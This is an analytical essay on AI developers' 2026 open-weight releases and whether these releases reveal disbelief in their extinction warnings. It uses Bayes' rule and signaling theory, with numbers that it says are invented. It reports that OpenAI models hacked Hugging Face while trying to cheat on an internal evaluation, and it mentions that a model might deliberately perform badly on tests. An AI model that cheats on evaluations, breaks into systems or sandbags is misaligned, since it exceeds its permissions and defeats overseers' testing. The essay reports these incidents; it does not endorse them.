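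Government policy also gives Chinese developers reasons to publish weights. The Chinese government has encouraged open-source AI, and American limits on chip exports make it harder for Chinese companies to run a large service on their own computers, while publishing the weights lets customers use their own chips. These reasons probably apply even more to Shanghai AI Laboratory, which depends less on sales than Z.ai does. But no public evidence shows that officials asked Z.ai to publish GLM-5.3, and a general policy of openness would not have required the company to publish this model so soon.

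Z.ai may also think openness reduces the risk of hacking. A defender with a good model can find and fix a flaw before an attacker exploits it, which is harder to do against a biological virus. For example, the AI company Hugging Face said it had used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when a rogue OpenAI agent broke into its systems. Someone could hold this view and still fear biological weapons or a loss of control. Z.ai's conduct would fit that position better if it had also published tests for those dangers or given software maintainers a longer head start. Anthropic gave defenders months with Mythos Preview, while Z.ai gave its launch partners about two weeks with GLM-5.3 before everyone else got it.

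Z.ai's leaders need not have lied in Seoul. Signing required little of the company in 2024, when its models were much weaker, and it may have meant the promise without working out what it would do when a model became both dangerous and profitable. Still, the release of GLM-5.3 is stronger evidence against the sincerity of a developer's stated concern than the release of gpt-oss was. But that evidence concerns hacking, and few people who warn of extinction expect hacking alone to cause it.

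### The effect on later releases

GLM-5.3 also makes it easier to justify the next release of an equally capable model, as GLM-5.2 did for less capable models. The developer can now truthfully say that attackers already have one. OpenAI might be able to cite GLM-5.3 to invoke the clause in its framework that lets it relax its own requirements.

The argument covers only the dangers that GLM-5.3 already poses, so a developer could not use it to excuse a model that was equally good at hacking but much better at biology. How easily people can run a model also matters. Just storing Kimi K3's weights at half a byte each would take 1,400 gigabytes, or 18 chips of a kind that can run gpt-oss-120b on a single chip. Most criminals would have to rent that much hardware, and the company renting it out might notice what they were doing. If another developer published a model with the same abilities that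 fit on a laptop, far more people could use those abilities, even though the model's test scores would show no added risk.

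## OpenAI and Anthropic in the 2026 dispute over open weights

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, and they run companies that depend on selling access to closed models. OpenAI has also published the weights of gpt-oss, while Anthropic has never published the weights of a language model. In July 2026, after the launch of Kimi K3, OpenAI signed a letter defending open weights and Anthropic declined. Since gpt-oss, the companies have behaved much more alike than their public positions imply, although the signatures suggest that only Anthropic fears open weights.

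### The letter of 24 July

On 17 July Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which cost far less than the American models it nearly matched, and promised to publish the weights within ten days. The company was soon accused of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's closed model, Claude Fable 5, but denied doing so. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that secretly copied American models on a large scale, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) noted that the Trump administration was also reportedly reviving a push to ban Chinese models.

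On 24 July Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, used his first post on X to share Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter, which had 25 signers, urged Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Tom's Hardware observed that none of the signers sold access to a closed frontier model. Meta was at least moving toward doing so, since it was testing paid access to Muse Spark.

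Much of the letter is about business. The signers argue that open models make AI cheaper for small organisations and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. On safety, they admit that developers lose control of weights after publishing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they expect attackers to have advanced AI anyway, so they want defenders to have models of similar strength. They also argue that closed models can leak or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that if everyone relies on a few of them, one failure can do a great deal of damage.

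That month, the signers gained a good example of an open model helping to defend against a closed developer's models. OpenAI confirmed that its own models had hacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on an internal evaluation, according to Forlini (2026) in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*. Hugging Face, one of the original signers, had used the open model GLM-5.2 to defend itself.

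The example is about hacking, though, as is most of the letter's safety argument. The signers do not discuss biological weapons or loss of control, or say at what level of capability a developer should keep its weights private. They favour protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which is a poor rule for a release that nobody can recall. OpenAI's own *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before harm occurs.

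OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign the first version of the letter. Altman said he was glad to see support for open-weight models, which The State of AI called a mild thing to say about a letter he had chosen not to sign. OpenAI then signed, and Google followed by the end of the weekend. The later edition, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), also lists Amazon and SpaceX. The letter had 235 corporate signers by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), but Anthropic was not among them.

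OpenAI's signature is weak evidence of what its leaders believe. The letter does not oblige anyone to publish a model, and OpenAI signed only after journalists had reported its absence. OpenAI's position had not changed much, since its president, Greg Brockman, had told journalists on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing", though he avoided explicitly opposing a ban.

OpenAI opposed a ban on Chinese models even though it would have removed some of OpenAI's cheapest competitors. Forlini suggests that OpenAI feared letting the government decide which models companies may offer. In June the administration had effectively forced two of Anthropic's models off the market, and OpenAI had to work closely with officials before it could release GPT-5.6 Sol.

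### Amodei's reply

Amodei answered on 27 July in a post published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good because they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them.

His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military dominance or repression. Open weights have little to do with this fear. He pointed out that the most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese company trains in secret and gives only to the army and the security services.

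Open weights matter more to his second fear, which covers cyberattacks, biological attacks and serious alignment problems, in which models pursue goals their developers did not intend. He thinks open models may be riskier than closed ones in these cases, partly because nobody can withdraw them. But he thinks banning American businesses from using them would not help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

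Amodei asked for three other measures. The United States should keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and it should act against large-scale distillation, which he thinks lets Chinese developers get within a few months of American ones. Governments should also require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before its release. Weaker models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt. The tests would have to be worldwide to work, so China would need to agree. Amodei thinks China might, at least on biological weapons, because it has as much to lose from them as anyone.

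He agreed with the letter about competition and customer control, but did not agree that openness necessarily favours defenders. His counterexample is biology. He fears that attackers could use widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case, as it did under Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. The letter's argument about defenders does not address this case, because it relies on finding and repairing flaws in software.

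Amodei treats the question as one that tests should settle. He allows that new methods might make open models safer, and mentions research on modular training, the approach behind GRAM. But open and closed models are hard to test on equal terms, because a developer can correct a test's mistake after release only if the model is closed. A regulator that accounted for this would fine-tune open models to be harmful before testing them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and might then keep most of the strongest ones off the market, even under a rule that formally treated all models alike.

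### Whose business the arguments protect

Critics, including White House AI adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business model, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reported that the company reached a valuation of $965 billion in May and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

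Masnick (2026) made the charge most fully in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, whose headline also said that the company wanted to ban everything that made such models good. He compared distillation to learning from other people's work, as Anthropic had done when it trained its own models, partly on pirated books. He also warned that American restrictions would lead programmers around the world to build on Chinese models.

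The headline goes too far. Amodei did not propose to ban distillation in general, and his tests would not cover most open models. Masnick weakens his own case by doubting that distillation explains Kimi K3's quality. If distillation contributes so little, a crackdown on it would not make open models much worse. But he is right that Amodei's proposals would help Anthropic. Fewer chips would hold back its Chinese competitors, and a crackdown on distillation would stop them from copying Claude.

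Amodei replied that protecting American AI companies from competition "has never been my goal". The best evidence for this is that he opposed a ban on Chinese open models, which would have protected Anthropic more directly than anything he asked for. This evidence is not strong, because nearly the whole industry already opposed the ban, and supporting it would have made Anthropic even less popular. He also noted that he had set out his two main fears in an essay six months earlier, well before Kimi K3. This shows that he did not invent them for the dispute, although Anthropic was already selling closed models when he wrote the essay.

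Mandatory testing, by contrast, would also burden Anthropic. The company had proposed a regulator modelled on the one that certifies aircraft and had supported state laws on AI. But after the White House raised a security vulnerability that summer, Anthropic disputed its severity, and the resulting export controls kept the company's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks. A company can sincerely want regulation and still think a regulator has made a mistake, but critics could reasonably ask whether Anthropic would accept the result of a test it failed.

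The signers had interests of their own.

| Company | Position in July 2026 | How the position could help its business |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Promoted the letter | Anyone who runs an open model needs chips |
| Replit, which sells AI programming tools | Signed at once | It builds on other companies' models and gains when they get cheaper |
| OpenAI | Signed after the first version | It wants less government control over what it may release |
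| Anthropic | Did not sign; opposed a ban; asked for tests and action on distillation | It sells only closed models, which free ones undercut |

Artzi (2026) complained in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on every side had kept the debate shallow. The debate is also weak evidence of what anyone believed, because each company argued for what served its own interests.

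Commercial motives could therefore explain keeping weights closed as well as they explain publishing them. Anyone who suspects OpenAI of releasing gpt-oss to win over developers has as much reason to suspect Anthropic of withholding Claude's weights to protect its sales. Anthropic's refusal is consistent with Amodei's warnings, but a company that made its money the same way and had no concern about extinction risk would probably refuse too. Axios pointed out that OpenAI and Google still depended on the closed business model that Anthropic was left to defend.

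Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to limit Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders is more informative than its refusal to sign. The restriction cost it revenue, although withholding a model as too dangerous to sell is also good publicity. It suggests that Anthropic takes the danger of hacking seriously, but the decision was about who could use a closed model, not whether to release weights.

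The other is its treatment of old models. Anthropic's first Claude models, from 2023, are far weaker than models anyone can now download, so publishing one would add almost no danger and would provide some of the public good that Amodei described. Anthropic has published none of them. It might worry that attackers would use an old model to find tricks that work on a new one, or that the weights would reveal something useful to competitors. It may also see no benefit. Anthropic therefore withholds more than Amodei's argument about dangerous capabilities requires, as OpenAI did when it kept GPT-4o's weights private.

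### What OpenAI has published since gpt-oss

OpenAI has released very few open-weight models of any kind since August 2025, although its record is usually taken to show that it publishes safe models and withholds dangerous ones. On 29 October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that these are versions of the two gpt-oss models, fine-tuned to sort messages according to a safety policy that the user writes. A company might use them to decide which posts on its website break its rules. They added little danger because anyone could already download and retrain the original gpt-oss models.

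By April 2026 OpenAI's page on Hugging Face also listed circuit-sparsity, a research model with 0.4 billion parameters, about 1/300 the size of gpt-oss-120b. That spring OpenAI also released the Privacy Filter, which finds personal information in a text so that the user can remove it, according to LLM Reference's *OpenAI Privacy Filter Models by OpenAI* (2026). The model labels words in existing text and does not generate text.

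OpenAI does not seem to have released the weights of another general-purpose language model since gpt-oss. Its list of releases from July to early November 2026 contains no open weights. In October, Nathan Lambert showed students at Harvard a timeline of important open models in which gpt-oss is OpenAI's only entry (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*). OpenAI released its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November through its own products and paid service (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

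| Date | Model | What OpenAI did | Danger rating or purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Kept closed | Treated as High in biology |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss | Published | Below High |
| August 2025 | gpt-5-thinking | Kept closed | Treated as High in biology |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-safeguard | Published | Sorts messages by a safety policy |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Kept closed | Treated as High in cybersecurity |
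| By April 2026 | circuit-sparsity | Published | Research |
| By April 2026 | Privacy Filter | Published | Finds personal information |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Kept closed | Critical in cybersecurity |
| September 2026 | An unreleased model | Held back entirely | Researchers had security concerns |

The table fits the view that OpenAI's openness depends on capability. OpenAI has not published the weights of any model that it treats as High or Critical, and every model it has released this way is either below High or too specialised to be much use to an attacker. The table also fits the view that this openness depends on commercial interest, since none of the released models competes with the company's best products.

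The 16 months without a successor to gpt-oss should help to distinguish between these explanations, because a developer that fears dangerous capabilities ought to stop publishing weights once its models have those capabilities, even if customers complain. Some customers did complain, and in *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*, a user of OpenAI's forum asked for a new version distilled from GPT-5.5 and specified how many languages it should support.

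But under either explanation, OpenAI would have released no new open-weight model. When it released gpt-oss, it could match the best open models and stay below the High threshold. By June 2026, GLM-5.2 was about as good at short hacking tasks as GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treated as High. A new gpt-oss that could compete with GLM-5.2 might therefore have crossed the threshold, and a weaker one would have attracted fewer developers. OpenAI could still have released a small model, as Google did with Gemma 4 and Meta did with Muse Glimmer. It has not explained why it didn't, and it would have lost nothing by saying that it had stopped for safety reasons.

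Marginal-risk reasoning explains the silence less well. After the release of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, OpenAI could have argued that releasing a model much stronger than gpt-oss would add little danger. It does not seem to have used the clause in its framework that lets it relax its requirements after a rival's release. Either OpenAI gives absolute risk more weight than that clause suggests, or it saw no commercial reason to publish a model that strong.

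### Slowing Astra and holding back a model

OpenAI's treatment of its closed models is better evidence that it acts on its warnings. In early August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and it paused some work and slowed the model's development (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On 18 August OpenAI linked the growing danger to the break-in at Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra.

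Further tests confirmed the rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, explains that with suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI launched Astra two days later with stronger safeguards. The episode lasted about four weeks, slightly longer than the 25-day delay of gpt-oss.

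OpenAI sold Astra despite its Critical rating, but because of that rating it limited access to the strongest hacking tools and monitored customers. Both conditions depend on OpenAI keeping the weights. OpenAI had signed a letter arguing that defenders need models as strong as the attackers'. With Astra, it tried to meet that need by choosing which defenders got access, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview.

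On 28 September OpenAI went further and said it was holding back a new model because its own researchers had raised security concerns. *OpenAI CEO announces new AI agent and avoids mention of security concerns* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Altman did not mention this model at the company's developer conference the next day. If OpenAI used warnings of danger mainly as advertising, the conference would have been a good place to repeat them, though the company had already made headlines the day before.

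OpenAI's decision to withhold a finished model is good evidence that some of its staff are seriously worried and that its leaders sometimes listen, because holding back a product costs money and the pressure to do so came from people who knew the model well. The financial loss may have been small, since OpenAI released another new model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on the day of the conference. The decision also does not show how OpenAI would choose between safety and the benefits of an open release, because the company was not known to be considering open weights for the withheld model.

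### "Pacing the Frontier" and Dean Ball

On 28 July, the day after Amodei's post, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

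Fortune (2026) reported that the signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. Altman is not among the leading OpenAI signers listed there, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that he said the next day he had discussed the "need" to slow AI.

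| Company | Letter on open weights | Employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" on the first day | Newest main model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Did not sign | 546, or 9.8% | Closed |
| OpenAI | Signed after the first version | 350, or 3.3% | Closed |
| Google | Signed after the first version | 199, or 1.9% | Closed |
| Meta | Signed at once | 62 in a slightly earlier count | Closed |
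| SpaceX, which owns the Grok models | Signed after the first version | Conspicuously missing, according to thezvi | Closed |

The percentages are rough because they rely on staff numbers from LinkedIn. The figure for Meta comes from *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list made when it had 1,134 signers. Of these, 267 were anonymous, perhaps because they did not want their employers to know.

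OpenAI supported both documents within a few days. The first is about publishing models and the second is about how fast companies develop them, so the two are compatible in principle but may conflict in practice. An international agreement to slow down would have to include the companies that publish the strongest open models, and it could not affect weights people had already downloaded. OpenAI seemed aware of this and said it wanted to work on the problem with the open-source community and other labs.

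The statement is close to the request a reluctant competitor would make for binding rules. It supports the idea that people at these companies feel trapped in a race, but a race alone would not explain why any of them publish weights.

The signers from OpenAI disagreed about how bad things were. Leo Gao, a researcher, described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and thought survival depended on a coordinated slowdown. A colleague who posts as viemccoy opposed stopping and, addressing followers who wanted faster progress, promised to fight any attempt at a permanent pause. Most of OpenAI's staff did not sign, which could mean disagreement, caution or lack of interest.

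Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, also signed. He wrote that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be "negligent". Eleven days earlier, he had published a long post about Kimi K3 that was very different in tone from the letter OpenAI was about to support. He warned that open models could make AI "ungovernable", and that a world dominated by them could end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as a public service. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that he called this future "a dystopian hellscape".

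Ball objected mainly on economic grounds, calling open models "inherently decelerationist" because he thought they discouraged investment in the frontier. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replied that he misunderstood how markets create value. Moonshot's experience is also evidence against his argument. It had to stop taking new subscribers after three days because it could not meet demand, even though it planned to give Kimi K3 away.

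Ball's objection that open weights could make frontier AI development unprofitable is odd for somebody worried about catastrophe. If open models really slowed investment in more powerful AI, people who fear an uncontrolled acceleration might welcome them. The objection is also what one would expect from an executive at a company that sells closed models. Amodei instead objects to open weights because they could help someone kill a great many people.

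But Ball also praised Kimi K3 in his post and rejected the idea that distillation explained its quality, although his employer, OpenAI, would have benefited if people had believed it. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert described him as personally supportive of open models. According to Dellinger's *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (2026), Ball wrote that he "might be fine" with open weights at this level of marginal risk and was mainly surprised that the Chinese government allowed them.

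Within two weeks, OpenAI's president praised access to more models, its head of strategic futures warned where open models might lead, and its chief scientist asked for a way to slow the whole field. These statements do not show that OpenAI held a single belief about catastrophe. Altman had admitted in January 2025 that some of his colleagues did not share his view of open source. Some people who tested gpt-oss may have thought that publishing it was a mistake, and the people who argued for publishing it may have included some who never worried about extinction.

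## How strongly a release counts as evidence of disbelief

People inside one company can disagree about the danger, as OpenAI's staff did in July 2026, and outsiders rarely see their private messages. Outsiders therefore have to infer a leader's beliefs largely from what the company did.

| Developer and release | Leader's stated view of the risk | Distance from the frontier | Published misuse tests | Commercial reason to release | Later conduct |
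|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2 (2019) | Altman had called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence | Others had larger models by the full release | Partners studied fake news and propaganda | None obvious | Kept stronger language models closed until 2025 |
| Stability AI, Stable Diffusion (2022) | Mostaque signed both 2023 warnings, after the release | Close to the best image models | None for weapons, which an image model can't help build | Fame and investment | Charged businesses for newer models |
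| Meta, Llama 3.1 (2024) | Zuckerberg and LeCun dismissed it | About level with GPT-4o | Experiments with people planning attacks | Free improvements, and no model sales to lose | Closed its main models, then published one |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss (2025) | Altman signed the extinction statement | About level with o4-mini, which OpenAI was about to replace | Fine-tuning for harm in biology and hacking | Customers who must run models themselves | No known general-purpose successor; slowed Astra |
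| xAI, Grok 2.5 (2025) | Musk: 10 to 20% | A year old and behind several open models | None for this model | Few sales to lose | Promised Grok 3, apparently without releasing it |
| Google, Gemma 4 (2026) | Hassabis: "non-zero" | Below Gemini 3 Pro, near the top of open models | For Gemma 2 and 3, without fine-tuning for harm | Customers for Google's chips | Hassabis asked for binding tests |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 (2026) | Company promised to withhold models with intolerable risks | 6 to 7 months behind in hacking | Hacking scores, but no safety results | Foreign and security customers | Earned substantial revenue from security work |
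| Anthropic, no release | Amodei: 10 to 25% | Not applicable | For closed models only | None; it sells only closed models | Limited Mythos Preview to defenders |

The stated risks are hard to compare. According to a record kept by the Future of Life Institute (2025), Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, and his later estimate of 10 to 20 per cent was for the chance that AI "goes bad", which need not mean extinction. Altman's best-known phrase for the worst case, "lights out for all of us", includes no probability.

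There are also too few cases, and they differ too much, to measure how often worried and unworried leaders each publish weights, so the inference has to rest on what each kind of leader would probably do.

### The charge of disbelief

Critics of AI companies often argue that leaders who really expected a catastrophe would behave differently. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch makes this argument in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, pointing out that the AI leaders who called for a pause in 2023 did not keep to one. It suggests that they really wanted to distract politicians from existing harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes, and from the EU's AI Act, which was then being negotiated. It compares this to Musk's promotion of the hyperloop in 2013, which it says he used to try to stop a high-speed railway in California, although the hyperloop existed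 only in theory.

Some people in online debates about AI safety go further and say that the leaders are either lying or deceiving themselves. They argue that the leaders' conduct shows a preference for a little more money, power and status over a lot more safety for everyone.

These critics mostly argue from the fact that the companies build powerful AI at all, and few argue from open weights. Naveen Rao of Databricks came close when he complained of OpenAI's mixed messages about openness, but a company can be inconsistent about openness and still believe its own warnings.

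Releasing a strong model's weights should be stronger evidence of disbelief than building the model. A leader who fears catastrophe can still excuse building powerful AI by arguing that someone worse would otherwise build it first. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström traces this reasoning through the industry's history, from OpenAI's founders, who distrusted DeepMind, to the founders of Anthropic and xAI, who later distrusted OpenAI. But this argument does not excuse releasing the weights, because that gives the model to the people the leader distrusts.

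Others reject the charge that the warnings are a corporate publicity stunt. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that this idea was "demonstrably false", according to openparliament.ca. He said that concerns about extinction were decades old and predated OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought the chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote their products, but were mainly desperate for something to defuse a race towards a technology that scared them. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* likewise notes that Musk has warned of the danger for over a decade.

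Häggström calls it "untenable" to suppose that the leaders are unaware of the risk, given how often they have talked about it. This is right about awareness, but their talking about the risk doesn't show that they are sincere. Krueger's history shows that the companies did not invent the fear, but leaders can still repeat it without believing it.

A better reply is that someone who completely believes the warning can still act much as a disbeliever would. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines an OpenAI engineer who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, but also that Google would destroy the world anyway if OpenAI shut down. On that view, staying in the job barely changes the odds, and it pays extremely well.

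### What a choice can reveal

The phrase "revealed preference" comes from economics. In 1938 Paul Samuelson set out to describe people's behaviour using only their choices, without relying on things nobody could observe, such as how much satisfaction a shopper gets from a purchase. Beck (2024) explains in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that economists later worked out how to build a full ranking of someone's preferences from consistent choices, and how to use that ranking to predict new choices.

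Many philosophers object that a choice shows what people want only if we know what they believe. In an example that Beck repeats, Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado. An observer might wrongly conclude that Sam loves wasabi. Hausman (2000) argues in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* that the notion of revealed preference is so unclear that economists should abandon it.

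To infer an AI leader's beliefs from a release, outsiders would need to know what the leader wants. Someone who publishes a risky model may think it is harmless, or may know it is dangerous and care more about winning.

Ramsey (1931), in *Truth and probability*, proposed measuring how strongly people believe something by the odds at which they will bet on it. If someone will pay up to 30 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, they presumably think the chance of rain is about 30 per cent. The method works because everyone can see the stakes. A release is also a bet, but outsiders don't know what the leader expects to gain from it or how much the leader would mind losing.

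### Bayes' rule, with invented numbers

Uncertain evidence can still be worth something. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a new fact should change someone's confidence, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of belief after a release = odds of belief before it × (chance that a believer would release ÷ chance that a disbeliever would release)

The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the release is under the two hypotheses. If the ratio is 1, the release is no evidence either way. The further it falls below 1, the more strongly the release suggests disbelief.

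The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an observer is 70 per cent confident that a leader believes the warning, perhaps because the leader gave it before having anything to sell. The odds are 70 to 30, or about 2.33. The company then releases the weights of a weak model, which believers would do 40 per cent of the time and disbelievers 60 per cent. Multiplying the odds by the ratio of 40 to 60, or 0.67, gives new odds of about 1.56. The observer's confidence falls only to 61 per cent, though people often treat such a release as proof of hypocrisy.

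If the model is dangerous, developers that believe their own warnings might publish it only 5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for those that don't. Even disbelievers may hold back because they worry about lawsuits. The ratio is then 0.1, and confidence that the developer believes its warnings falls to 19 per cent.

In the next case, leaders also have a strong commercial reason to publish, which persuades half of those who would otherwise have held back, whatever they believe about the risk.

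| Invented case | Believers who release | Disbelievers who release | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after a release | Confidence if the company withholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 40% | 60% | 0.67 | 61% | 78% |
| Weak model, strong commercial reason | 70% | 80% | 0.88 | 67% | 78% |
| Dangerous model | 5% | 50% | 0.10 | 19% | 82% |
| Dangerous model, strong commercial reason | 52.5% | 75% | 0.70 | 62% | 82% |

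The commercial reason moves the ratio towards 1 in both cases, because more of the releases now happen for reasons unrelated to belief. The effect is larger for the dangerous model, where confidence that the developer believes its warnings falls only to 62 per cent instead of 19. This is little comfort to anybody worried about the model, because even a developer that believes its warnings would release it half the time if given a commercial reason.

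Withholding a dangerous model raises the observer's confidence that the developer believes its warnings only from 70 to 82 per cent, because half of the developers that disbelieve their warnings would have withheld it too. The evidence is weaker still if the company makes its money from closed models, as Anthropic does, because nearly all such companies would withhold the model whatever they believed.

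The observer can multiply by the ratio for each further piece of evidence only if the pieces are independent. Treated as independent, three releases that are each weak evidence, with a ratio of 0.67, would bring confidence down to 41 per cent. But if all three follow from one business plan, the second and third add almost nothing to the first.

Public warnings can also be weighed by how much more likely they are to come from someone who believes them than from someone who doesn't. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in a post that the chance of human extinction within the next decade was over 10 per cent and that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people took the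 post for either a disastrous blunder or calculated "fear marketing". Admitting to having no plan is unlikely to help sell shares, which suggests that Hubinger was sincere. But the post is much weaker evidence of what Anthropic's executives believe.

### The decision a believer faces

The invented rates assumed that some believers would publish a weak model. Whether they should depends on how much difference the release makes. In the simplest version of the decision, a leader who wants to do the most good should publish if:

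benefit of the release > (chance of catastrophe with the release − chance without it) × loss from a catastrophe

When Altman announced gpt-oss, he wrote that OpenAI believed "far more good than bad will come from it", and gave the model's performance on difficult health questions as an example.

The formula uses the *added* chance of catastrophe from the release, which can be tiny even when the overall chance is large. A leader might think there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone, mostly because of systems that companies will build in the 2030s. Publishing a model like gpt-oss might raise that to 10.0001 per cent, or not change it at all. The leader can therefore publish a weak model without contradicting that estimate.

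The formula can also be used in reverse, but it gives only an upper limit on how much a leader thinks a release adds to the chance of catastrophe. Suppose a leader thinks publishing a model would do as much good as saving 1,000 lives, and counts a catastrophe as the loss of all 8 billion people now alive. If the leader publishes it, outsiders can infer that the leader puts the added chance of catastrophe below one in 8 million. The leader's overall estimate could still be zero, 10 per cent or 50 per cent.

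### A risk too small to test for

The believer's defence is most vulnerable here, because being sure of one in 8 million requires extraordinary confidence. Häggström considers a one-in-a-million chance that a new model kills everyone. With 8 billion people alive, that comes to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He was writing about GPT-5, a closed model, in a paper dated the day after OpenAI published gpt-oss. His arithmetic applies equally to open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw.

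No capability test can rule out a risk that small. Even if testing for catastrophe were as simple as counting failed trials, testers would need about 3 million trials without a failure to be 95 per cent sure that the failure rate was below one in a million. Some of the biology tests for gpt-oss had about a hundred questions or fewer. Häggström adds that no finite set of tests covers every situation a model will encounter, that people keep discovering new abilities for months after a launch, and that a clever enough model might deliberately do badly on the tests. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it reported that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources, which is a much weaker claim than a risk below one in a million.

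But Häggström does not treat the 8,000 deaths as decisive. Multiplying a minute probability by an enormous loss causes problems, as in Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. Anyone who took such calculations literally could hardly cross the street, because that also has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in disaster. He would ignore a risk of 10⁻³⁰ and thinks the acceptable level is higher than that, but doesn't say how much higher.

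Others accept far more risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would not halt AI development for an extinction risk below 2 per cent, because he thinks AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström points out that this limit can't apply to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 per cent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

The believer's best answer is that withholding a model also changes the odds of catastrophe. If OpenAI had kept gpt-oss closed, some of its users would have chosen a Chinese model whose developer had reported no comparable tests. Safety researchers would have had one less model to study, and a few companies would have had slightly more control over AI. If any of this raises the chance of catastrophe by more than one in a million, which no test can rule out either, the same calculation makes withholding the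 deadlier choice.

People who take the danger seriously disagreed about whether gpt-oss made things better or worse. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought there was about a 25 per cent chance that people would look back and judge the larger model to have been High on OpenAI's scale, but he still concluded that publishing it made the world safer on balance. The blogger thezvi reported Greenblatt's view in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* but called the release "a huge mistake", mainly because Chinese developers could learn from the model's written reasoning and catch up faster. He thought OpenAI's leaders had "caved" to pressure, but he did not conclude that they disbelieved their warnings, and he praised the tests as the first serious attempt by anyone to face the problem.

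This answer can excuse almost any release, because a leader who wants to publish can always find some way in which publishing might help. It is most plausible when the harm and the benefit are both too small to measure, as they probably were for gpt-oss. It becomes less plausible as the model gets more dangerous, because the harm then shows up in tests while the benefit remains a guess. A model that can build working attacks on a current web browser adds a risk that people can see, so the claim that withholding it might be worse needs evidence.

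### Which precautions cost enough to be informative

Since a release often reveals little, outsiders also look at the precautions around it. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) gives the classic account of when such conduct is informative. An employer can't see which applicants are capable, but may be able to tell from their education, even if they learned nothing useful. This works if a degree takes capable people less effort than it takes others, so that only capable people find it worth getting.

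Withholding a model can work the same way. In another invented example, a company gains $100 million in goodwill if it withholds a dangerous model and $300 million if it publishes. A disbeliever publishes. A believer who values the expected harm at $250 million would net only $50 million by publishing, so it withholds, and outsiders can tell the two apart. But if publishing were worth only $60 million, both would withhold, and if it were worth $600 million, both would publish. The choice is informative only when publishing is worth more than withholding, but by less than the harm the believer expects.

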